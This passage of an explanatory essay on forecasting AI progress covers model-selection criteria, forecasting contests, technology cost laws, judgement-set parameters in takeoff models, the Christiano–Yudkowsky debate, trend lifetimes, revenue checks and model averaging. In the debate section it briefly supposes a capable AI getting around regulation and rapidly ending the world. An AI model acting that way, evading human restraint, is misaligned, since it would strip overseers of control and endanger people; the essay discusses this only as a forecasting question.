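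van Ommen's simulations show how much the best choice of curve can depend on where the prediction is. He drew 100 noisy points from a V-shaped curve and let several methods choose among polynomials of up to the sixth degree. The AIC, corrected for small samples, chose about the fifth degree on average. A version of his own method that considers the particular input chose a similar degree at the centre of the data. Four standard deviations away, it chose either a flat line or a sloping one. He recommends this method only to people who want predictions, because the chosen curve changes from one input to the next and is hard to interpret.

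In other simulations, where the new inputs came from much the same range as the old ones, the methods performed similarly. With 60 data points, for example, the version of the AIC that allows for new inputs had about 5% less error than the ordinary AIC, and the BIC did better than both.

A criterion can also select a badly wrong model if the forecaster measures error on the wrong scale, as Ge and colleagues did by using minutes. Even if refitting METR's exponential to minimise that error had cut it by three-quarters, their S-curve's error would still have been 68% lower than the exponential's. The AIC requires only a 12.5% reduction, so it would have selected the S-curve, whose ceiling Claude Opus 4.6 soon passed.

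### Forecasting contests

In other fields, researchers can avoid some of these problems by counting which methods predicted better. In *Simple versus complex forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2015) reviewed 32 papers with 97 comparisons between simple and complex methods. The simple method was better or about as good in 84% of the comparisons. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods' errors were 27% larger on average.

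The result was similar for different kinds of forecast. Simple methods did about as well as complex ones, or better, in 51 of 62 comparisons of extrapolations and in 19 of 23 comparisons of causal models, which predict something from what drives it. In one study of air travel, a basic method that mostly extends recent values had errors about 11% smaller than those of ten econometric models, which used more information.

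But Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand and explain it, regardless of how many variables it has. One of their best examples is a model of American presidential elections that uses all 27 variables from nine earlier models. It gives each variable the same weight instead of estimating the weights from past elections. Its errors were 48% lower than those of the typical earlier model. Including more causes improved the forecasts, as long as the model didn't have to estimate a separate weight for each one from a handful of elections.

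Green and Armstrong call their estimates crude, because the studies they reviewed defined simplicity differently and they had to judge which methods were complex. Armstrong was also not neutral, having published a review favouring simple methods in 1984. But they repeatedly asked other researchers for evidence favouring complex methods, and they published their ratings so that readers could check them.

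Some of Green and Armstrong's evidence comes from the M competitions, in which forecasters predict future values of many economic and business data series. In the first competition, the two simplest suitable methods had errors 34% smaller than the more complex ones on 1,001 series. The advantage was 27% in the second competition and nearly 1% in the third. Green and Armstrong suspect that by then contestants had learned which simple methods were hard to beat and had built them into their entries.

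More complex methods did better in two later competitions. One of them, the M4 competition of 2018, tested forecasts on 100,000 time series. The winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined a traditional smoothing method with a neural network, and his errors were nearly 10% smaller than those of the organisers' main benchmark, an average of three simple methods. Of the 17 most accurate entries, 12 were combinations of mostly statistical methods. The six entries that used only machine learning did badly, and none beat the benchmark.

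Machine learning did much better in the M5 competition of 2020, where contestants forecast sales at Walmart. The best entries used large collections of decision trees trained on many products at once. The winner's errors were about 22% smaller than those of the best simple benchmark. Still, only 7.5% of the more than 5,500 teams beat that benchmark, so a complex method chosen at random would probably have done worse than the benchmark.

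Complex methods won in these contests when they could learn from thousands of related series. METR has one series with a few dozen AIs, so its data is more like that of the earlier competitions. Combining forecasts also worked well in the contests, and that result is easier to apply to METR's data. In van Ommen's simulations with several input variables, weighted averages of the candidate models also predicted better than the single model selected with each criterion. Averaging an exponential with an accelerating curve might therefore give a better forecast than picking one, though there is too little data to estimate good weights.

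Another lesson from these contests is to damp a trend, so that it gradually flattens, when a forecaster is unsure whether it will continue. Green and Armstrong recommend this, and it works well for sales, which rarely grow at the same rate for long. But damping would have made most forecasts of AI progress since 2025 worse, because they were already too low.

### The falling cost of technology

Records of technology costs resemble AI progress more closely because they cover decades of exponential improvement. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used rolling tests to compare six formulas on 62 technologies.

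The best formula was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was close behind. The two were hard to tell apart because production also tended to grow exponentially. For example, if cost falls 20% per doubling and cumulative production doubles every two years, both laws give a fall of about 11% a year.

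Wright's law and Moore's law would give different forecasts if production slowed. If production began to double only every four years, Wright's law would predict a 36% fall in cost over the next eight years, while Moore's law would still predict 59%. A takeoff model without feedback and a trend extrapolation differ in the same way when growth in computing power slows. The tests show that the simpler law is good enough while inputs grow steadily, but they can't show that it would remain good enough if inputs stopped growing steadily.

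Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, asked how large the errors of such forecasts should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift, which means that each year's change is a constant plus a random shock. If the shocks are independent with variance σ², and a forecaster estimates the drift from m years of data, the variance of a forecast τ years ahead is:

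σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated drift. The full version of the model also allows for shocks that are correlated from year to year, and its predicted errors matched the actual errors well across 53 technologies.

If time horizons behaved like this, a forecaster with seven years of data would have a typical error of 2.5σ four years ahead and 4.9σ ten years ahead. With only the two years from 2024 to 2026, the errors would be 3.5σ and 7.7σ. A forecaster who uses only the recent trend because older AIs are supposedly irrelevant therefore needs much wider intervals.

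### Do these cases resemble AI?

Most of the series in the forecasting competitions have no strong feedback. For example, higher sales of one product at Walmart don't make Walmart better at increasing sales. Most of the forecasts also covered no more than 18 months, so they provide little evidence about how to forecast a change in the pace of progress several years from now.

Technology costs involve a feedback loop. A cheaper solar panel sells better, which gives manufacturers more experience and lowers the cost again. This loop has existed for decades in many industries without causing explosive growth, which is some evidence that simple exponential trends can continue despite feedback. Computer chips are the closest parallel to AI, since engineers have long used computers to design better chips, and progress was still roughly exponential.

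However, people did most of the research on all of these technologies, and a cheaper solar panel can't do a solar engineer's work. The takeoff equations imply accelerating growth only when the feedback loop is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, so they are consistent with steady progress in solar panels and chips. Roodman's record of the world economy is a better parallel because growth led to faster growth for most of history, and an extrapolation from before the Industrial Revolution was too low. The evidence from other fields therefore favours simple trends for the next year or two, but it weakens as AI takes over more of the research.

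### What a straight line assumes

A trend line is simpler only in some senses of the word. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* distinguishes several, including fewer causes, fewer adjustable parameters, fewer extraneous assumptions and a more unified explanation. A trend line has few parameters, but it doesn't explain anything, and it requires assuming that the combined effect of spending, hiring and new ideas will stay constant.

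A trend line is also straight only in the variable the forecaster has chosen. The logarithm of the horizon can be fitted as a straight line against either the date or the logarithm of computing power. Both lines have two fitted parameters, so the AIC gives them the same penalty, and counting parameters can't help a forecaster choose between them. They fit about equally well while computing power grows steadily. But if that growth halves, the line based on computing power rises half as fast over time, while the line based on the date doesn't change.

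Some questions can't be answered by extrapolating a trend over time. A government might want to know how much a limit on training runs would delay the Automated Coder, or an investor might ask what happens if AI companies can't raise more money. The trend line gives the same date in every case. It also can't represent a company that automates its research. To compare such scenarios, a forecaster has to model the inputs, even if the result is less accurate than the trend when nothing unusual happens.

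Green and Armstrong favour splitting a problem into parts when different forces affect the parts, there is reliable information about each, and the parts are easier to predict than the whole. In one study of traffic accidents, separate models for urban and other roads were more accurate in at least 76% of 63 comparisons. They add that splitting may not help if there is little data on each part, and that multiplying the parts together can multiply their errors.

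AI progress meets these conditions only in part. Forecasters can count chips and read companies' spending plans, so it makes sense to model computing power separately. But estimates of software progress range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, and the effect of automation on research is even less certain. If three factors are each uncertain by a factor of two and their errors are independent, their product is uncertain by a factor of 3.3. Whitfill and his co-authors avoided much of this problem by changing only the growth of computing power and leaving the rest of the trend alone.

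### Parameters set by judgement

The statistical case against extra parameters applies to parameters fitted to data. A modeller who fitted 33 parameters to 15 horizons could match every horizon exactly but would learn nothing about the next one. The AI Futures Project instead took a few values from data and set most of the others by judgement. A value guessed without looking at the horizons can't fit their noise, so it doesn't cause overfitting in the usual sense.

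For the same reason, Akaike's argument doesn't favour Kwa's model over the larger one. In METR's note, Kwa lists three risks of complex models: overfitting, sensitivity to assumptions, and being hard to understand. Kwa's own eight parameters are also mostly educated guesses, so his model's advantage lies in the last two. A reader can change each assumption and see how the forecast date changes.

Parameters set by judgment can instead carry the modeller's expectations into the result. Suppose, to exaggerate the effect, that a model simply multiplied its parameters together, and that a modeller who expected fast progress set each one 10% too high. The result would be 2.1 times too high with 8 parameters and 23 times too high with 33. If the 10% errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the result would typically be off by a factor of 1.3 with 8 parameters or 1.7 with 33. Real takeoff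 models aren't simple products, and many of their parameters have little effect on the result. Still, a slight bias in one direction does more damage than independent errors of the same size, and nobody could detect a 10% bias in a parameter that hasn't been measured.

A forecast can also depend heavily on a single number chosen by judgment. For *AI 2027*, Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would need an 80% horizon of 10 years, while Jurkovic assumed six weeks. Going from six weeks to 10 years takes more than six doublings, or over two years at their starting pace of 4.5 months per doubling.

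titotal objects to modellers who add such assumptions without enough support. An endless variety of curves rise faster than an exponential, so it isn't enough to argue that growth will accelerate. A modeller who wants to use a particular curve has to justify that one. The 10% reduction per doubling in *AI 2027* needed particular support, because it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

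The modellers gave some support for the figure by suggesting that extending an AI's horizon from a week to a year might be about twice as easy as extending it from an hour to a week. Each extension takes about six doublings, and 0.9^6 is 0.53, so the figure is consistent with that suggestion. titotal doubts the premise, because an amateur can often get through a week-long job with the help of tutorials, while a year-long one needs years of experience. AIs also have far more examples of short tasks to learn from. Neither side had data, so the figure still rested on a guess.

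Another of the modellers' arguments for acceleration actually implied slower progress. They took the shrinking delay between finishing a model and releasing it as a sign that growth was speeding up. But if GPT-4 was ready seven months before its release and a later model only one month before, the two were finished six months further apart than their release dates suggest, so progress was slower than it looked. Lifland agreed to drop the argument. He later raised his probability of superexponential growth anyway, after working out his other arguments in more detail. That may have been reasonable, but it shows that refuting one reason for an estimate based on judgement need not change the estimate.

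Lifland defends the use of judgement because modellers can't yet measure every factor that matters, and leaving one out is usually worse than estimating it. This is a strong argument against regarding a trend line as free of judgement. Extending the line means assuming, with certainty, that AI will have no effect on research beyond what is already in the trend. Few forecasters who considered that assumption directly would accept it.

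Lifland's best example concerns RE-Bench, the test of AI research engineering. titotal had objected that Lifland chose the ceiling of an S-curve himself instead of fitting it to the data. Fitting it gave a ceiling of 0.5. Lifland answered that this made no sense, because people had already written solutions that scored 1.0 and higher scores were clearly possible. By the end of 2025 the best AI had scored 1.13, so a forecaster who relied on the fit alone, without Lifland's knowledge of the test, would have been badly wrong.

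Lifland also concedes that he probably tuned his parameters somewhat towards his existing beliefs, though he tried not to, and that having so many free parameters is a reason to distrust the forecast. But the model also changed beliefs. Kokotajlo moved his own forecast back to 2028 largely because of it.

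## How forecasters decide which model to trust

Kokotajlo changed his forecast because of a model with many guessed parameters, and titotal thinks nobody should do that. Forecasters were arguing about when to trust a model long before METR measured time horizons. In September 2021, the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky spent an evening debating in a chat channel how fast takeoff would be. MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky works, published the transcript that November (MIRI, 2021).

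### Smooth trends and broken ones

Christiano argued in a 2018 essay that takeoff would be gradual, meaning that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. His main reason was that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already be changing the economy. A forecaster can therefore extend trends through the point where AI matches people, and ask how long AI then takes to become twice as useful. Christiano estimated about a year, not weeks. He still expected progress to accelerate. For example, AI might double the speed of all AI research, then double it again six months later, and again three months after that.

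He also had an explanation for when trends jump. He thought DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo improved so quickly because a large laboratory had taken over a problem that individual programmers used to work on. He expected companies to have invested trillions of dollars by the time AI could automate research, leaving few easy gains for a newcomer.

Yudkowsky replied that small changes to a design can cause large changes in what it does. In his published discussion with Christiano, he points out that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "technology" but nowhere near 10% of humanity's effect on the world. His other main example is a nuclear reactor in which each neutron releases k new ones on average. After 10,000 generations, the reaction has almost died out if k = 0.999 but has grown about 22,000-fold if k = 1.001. A trend line fitted to the reactor's output while k was below 1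 would not predict this growth.

He distrusted the trend in world output for a related reason. He thought regulation and bureaucracy keep growth near its usual rate and would still do so with moderately capable AI, but could not restrain an AI able to get around them, so output could stay on trend until the world ended.

The takeoff equations contain a similar threshold, but crossing it doesn't have to cause a jump, because each doubling of software efficiency may take only slightly less time than the last. A reactor also goes through thousands of neutron generations within minutes, whereas a multiplication factor of 1.001 adds up to 1.2% in a year if each pass through an AI company's feedback loop takes a month. Yudkowsky's scenario therefore requires much faster passes or a much stronger loop. He expected both from an AI that could rebuild itself and would suddenly become able to learn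 almost anything.

### Why they struggled to find a bet

Christiano objected that Yudkowsky kept describing events such as AlphaGo as surprises for gradualists without having predicted anything different himself. He asked for predictions about 2025 on which the two disagreed.

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find a bet about Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. Christiano expected its revenue to start somewhere below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two. He might have bet on "literally anything else" against Christiano's specific forecast, but Christiano wanted a single number, with one of them betting above it and the other below. They also considered betting on whether revenue would grow smoothly or in jumps, but couldn't agree on how to measure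 jumpiness. Slow adoption by programmers could smooth out revenue even if the AI improved in jumps.

A bet on economic growth had a different problem, because Yudkowsky could win it only if the world ended first. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky doubted this.

Christiano concluded from the discussion that Yudkowsky did not expect an unknown developer to suddenly produce a hugely profitable AI, even if one could suddenly produce an AI that ended the world. Forecasters therefore could not use AI profits to test which of them was right. The two disagreed greatly about the last stage of AI development but hardly at all about the next few years. Takeoff models and trend lines similarly agree about the years before 2025.

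Without agreed tests, the two sides kept interpreting the same events differently. In the follow-up discussion *Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky*, Christiano still thought Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo had been. In another, *Christiano and Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky called one result a tiny piece of evidence for Christiano's view. He also thought that EfficientZero, an AI reported to have learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames, would falsify that view if the report was true.

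Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually gave different probabilities for one event, an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. AIs from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky had rated this outcome at least twice as likely as Christiano had, so someone who had trusted both equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one on questions of this kind. The result is stronger evidence about how fast AI improves at mathematics than about whether takeoff will be sudden.

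### The trick that never works

Later in 2021, Yudkowsky made a broader case against dated forecasts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which targeted Cotra's biological anchors report. According to Astral Codex Ten, the report gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky replied with an imaginary dialogue that begins in 1988, when Hans Moravec used the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI for 2010. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky tells Moravec that such a prediction is very hard to get right. Moravec answers that this objection would count against any forecast, and Yudkowsky agrees.

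He accepted that people could foresee AI arriving eventually, since human brains prove that the problem has a solution, but he thought they could almost never foresee the date of a new invention until about two years beforehand. The computing power AI needs depends on methods that nobody has discovered yet, so an estimate based on the brain is little help in predicting it. Separately, he thought Cotra's dates were too late.

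Holden Karnofsky, whose organisation had commissioned the report, replied that it was meant to put an upper bound on the date, not to pinpoint it. He argued that if companies can eventually afford to train something as large as a brain by known methods, a better method can only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky had anticipated this defence in his dialogue, arguing that if better methods will probably arrive first, a distribution centred on 2050 is too late even as a rough upper bound.

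Later events partly supported both sides. Astral Codex Ten credits Cotra's report with predicting the current AI boom and finds that most of its disputed assumptions have held up, but no longer considers its headline date plausible. Yudkowsky was right that the date was too late, but his objection didn't provide a way to calculate the size of the error, while Cotra's explicit inputs did.

### Where forecasters stand now

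titotal's position resembles Yudkowsky's general objection, without his expectation of early AI. As a physicist, titotal wants a model to have strong conceptual justification or to match existing data before anyone makes decisions based on it, and thinks the *AI 2027* model had neither. titotal declines to offer an alternative, because another dated forecast would "only cement overconfidence". Instead, people should choose plans that work across a very wide range of outcomes and avoid any that would be disastrous if AI developed differently.

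The AI Futures Project also favours robust plans but argues that no one can avoid forecasting. Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a whole career. A person who thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI arriving before graduation might reasonably enrol. Someone who ignores AGI as too speculative is in effect assuming that it is far away, and avoiding all costly commitments amounts to assuming that it could be near.

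Lifland points out that "extreme uncertainty" about when AGI will arrive is compatible with very different forecasts. It could mean that AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 1,000 years, which gives a 0.3% chance during a three-year course, or it could mean taking AI executives' short timelines somewhat seriously, which gives a much higher chance. Lifland and Kokotajlo therefore prefer an imperfect explicit model, adjusted by judgement, to judgement alone. A published model also lets critics find mistakes, as titotal did.

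Lifland is right that people who must decide now need a probability, even a rough one, but a detailed takeoff model does not necessarily supply a better one than a trend line adjusted by judgement. The AI Futures Project itself guesses that quantitative trend extrapolation has a better track record than intuition, which supports METR's method at least as much as the project's own.

Thomas Kwa would prefer to use fewer quantities and measure them better, especially uplift. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he would rather extrapolate uplift than time horizons if good studies had measured uplift every six months. They disagree mainly about what to do until such studies exist.

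Some researchers at Epoch AI give reasons to expect slower change than time horizons suggest. Anson Ho asks why AIs that can do most one-hour tasks haven't taken over more of people's work, such as writing emails, which rarely takes an hour. Part of his answer is that the tasks in a job are hard to separate. If so, a forecaster could predict the horizon correctly and still expect automation much too early. This is a stronger objection to forecasts about the whole economy than to forecasts about coding at an AI company, because such a company can reorganise its work around its own AI.

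### Adjusting a model's answer

Lifland and Kokotajlo both treat their model's output as a starting point. In December 2025, Lifland's median from the model for the Automated Coder was late 2030, and he moved it to mid-2032. He did this partly because the model assumes training data will improve in step with algorithms, whereas a shortage of good data could slow progress. He also wanted to allow for mistakes in the model that nobody had found yet. He had allowed for such mistakes with the *AI 2027* model too, moving his forecast from December 2028 to 2030, and was glad he had.

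One forecaster moved the date by which he was 90% confident from 2062 to 2085, a far larger change than he made to his median. An undiscovered error in a model is most damaging to forecasts of the distant future, where the model has the least data behind it.

He adjusted the takeoff forecast in the opposite direction. The model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. It also doesn't account for companies with abundant AI labour switching to research that needs fewer experiments. He thought these omissions outweighed his general suspicion that unknown mistakes make forecasts too fast, so he raised his estimate of the chance of superintelligence within three years of an Automated Coder from 43% to 60%.

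Kokotajlo had reasons to move his timeline both earlier and later. He felt intuitively that an Automated Coder could not be more than five years away, and he had some private information that pointed to an earlier date. But he also wanted to be cautious, and he thought AI might still lack two important abilities, learning continuously on the job and learning from little data. He kept the model's median and widened the range, with a 9% chance of very rapid change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050.

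A forecaster who distrusts a model but doesn't know in which direction it errs will naturally widen the forecast's range. Moving the median requires a reason to expect errors in one direction. Lifland moved his because of his experience with one earlier model, but new data soon outweighed that reason. By April 2026 his median was mid-2030, earlier than the unadjusted model had given him in December. He had published both the model's median and his adjusted one, so other people could see how much his own judgement had changed the forecast.

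### How long a trend can last

A forecaster who uses a trend line has to decide how far to extend it. The AI Futures Project offers a rule of thumb, inspired by Lindy's law, that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has lasted so far. METR's trend began in 2019, so by this rule, at the end of 2025 it would probably continue until about 2032. The group would not confidently extend the trend for thirty years, and it acknowledges that its simulations, which run into the 2050s, become less reliable the further they go.

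The rule follows from a simple assumption, that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the trend's lifetime. If the trend is T years old, the chance that it lasts at least another x years is then

T ÷ (T + x)

When x equals T, this is one half. The table applies the formula to METR's trend since 2019 and to the faster one since 2024, using rounded ages for autumn 2026.

| Chance of lasting another | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 30 years |
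|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend since 2019 (7 years old) | 78% | 58% | 41% | 19% |
| Trend since 2024 (2.5 years old) | 56% | 33% | 20% | 8% |

The rule therefore favours the slower, older trend for long forecasts. It doesn't indicate whether a trend will end in a slowdown or an acceleration. It is also meant for someone who knows nothing else about the trend. A forecaster who expects the growth of computing power to slow after 2028, as OpenAI's projection implies, has a better reason than the trend's age to doubt that it will continue past that date.

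Expectations can also keep a trend going. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe how Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips and became the baseline for the industry's plans. Companies worked to stay on the curve because they expected their competitors to do the same. AI companies may treat capability trends the same way, which would help sustain those trends for as long as the companies can afford to keep up.

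### Revenue as a cross-check

Since so many forecasts depend on METR's tasks, forecasters look for evidence that doesn't. One option is to extrapolate AI companies' revenue until it makes up most of the world economy. At the end of 2025, the leading companies had about $20 billion of annualised revenue, growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, revenue would grow 5,000-fold in six years and reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031, close to Lifland's adjusted median.

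The answer depends on growth continuing at an extraordinary rate:

| Yearly growth | Revenue reaches $1 trillion | Revenue reaches $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold | late 2028 | around the end of 2031 |
| 3-fold | mid-2029 | autumn 2033 |
| 2-fold | autumn 2031 | spring 2038 |

Every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually levelled off. The AI Futures Project thinks AI could be an exception because it can, in principle, do every kind of work, but the group still gives revenue extrapolation less weight than its model. Nobody knows how much revenue would correspond to AGI, and revenue trends often change. Kokotajlo planned to shorten his timeline if revenue at least quadrupled in 2026 and to lengthen it if revenue only doubled.

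Revenue data is most useful for catching a large error in the benchmark forecasts. If time horizons kept doubling every few months while revenue stalled, the tasks in METR's suite would probably be a poor guide to useful work. Rising revenue is weaker evidence about takeoff. Yudkowsky thinks a company could build a dangerously capable AI before it had sold anything similar, so revenue would give no warning.

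Investment is only a partly independent check on AI forecasts. Sarma and colleagues note that the companies spending the most on AI often make the boldest claims about when AGI will arrive. Their spending and their forecasts can reinforce each other, and a company may also spend heavily only because it fears falling behind.

### Averaging over models

A forecaster who can't choose between two models can give each a weight and average their probabilities. Suppose that at the start of 2026 one model has a median date of January 2029 for some milestone, with an 80% range from mid-2027 to the start of 2032. A slower model has a median of January 2036 and an 80% range from 2031 to 2046. If the time to the milestone follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale in both models, the averages are:

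| Weight on the faster model | Median | 90% likely by | Chance before 2028 | Chance after 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2029 | start of 2032 | 23% | 0.1% |
| 75% | autumn 2029 | late 2037 | 17% | 6% |
| 50% | mid-2031 | late 2041 | 11% | 11% |
| 25% | January 2034 | early 2044 | 6% | 17% |
| 0% | January 2036 | start of 2046 | 0.1% | 23% |

Weighting the two models equally gives a combined median of mid-2031, a year earlier than the midpoint of their separate medians. That date is a poor summary of either model, because the milestone has an 87% chance of arriving by then under the faster model and a 13% chance under the slower one. Reporting only the combined median would hide this disagreement.

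The weights that forecasters give to the models matter most for the tails of the combined forecast. Adding the faster model to the slower one with a weight of 25% makes the median only two years earlier, but it raises the chance of arrival before 2028 about 40-fold. Whether the faster model deserves a weight of 25% or zero should therefore matter a great deal to a government preparing for an early arrival.

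Forecasters should adjust the weights as evidence comes in, in proportion to the probability each model assigned to what happened. Suppose the weights start out equal and the milestone hasn't been reached by January 2029, the faster model's median date. The faster model assigned that outcome a 50% chance and the slower one 99%, so the faster model's weight falls only from 50% to 34%. Checking the models' predictions about uplift or revenue would usually distinguish between them sooner.

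Averaging forecasts reduces error only if the models err in different ways. Suppose three forecasts each have a typical error of three years. Their average has a typical error of 1.7 years if the errors are independent, but 2.8 years if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. METR's trend line, the AI Futures Model and the conversion from Epoch AI's index to time horizons all depend on METR's measurements, so three similar dates from them should add little confidence. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors correlated even when they use different data.

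### What reviews of the field recommend

Nobody has found a tested way to decide how much weight to give each model. In 2023 Epoch AI reviewed existing forecasts and had its staff rate how much they trusted each one. Among the detailed models, they rated Cotra's biological anchors the highest, although its estimate of algorithmic progress was far too low. Such ratings summarise informed opinion, but they can't replace a record of how accurate each model's forecasts have been.

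Sarma and colleagues, who reviewed the field for the policy research organisation RAND, advise against simply averaging forecasts. They think it is more useful to understand what each one assumes, such as whether current methods are sufficient for AGI or how quickly AI can speed up its own development. They found no empirical basis for giving AI researchers, who know the technology, more or less weight than successful general forecasters. In one tournament, the two groups still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured discussion.

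The review also rates how robust different kinds of evidence are. It rates trends in computing power and investment highest, the continuation of scaling laws medium, and specific dates for AGI lowest. These ratings are themselves judgements about how consistent and independent the evidence is, not about how accurately it predicts AGI. The review discloses that language models wrote most of its first draft, which people then checked and revised.

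Like titotal, the review advises governments to plan for several plausible futures instead of optimising for one date. It also recommends that they decide in advance what evidence would change their plans. Its proposed triggers include AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research. The review recommends that independent groups check the models' code, vary the main assumptions and compare predictions with outcomes as they come in.
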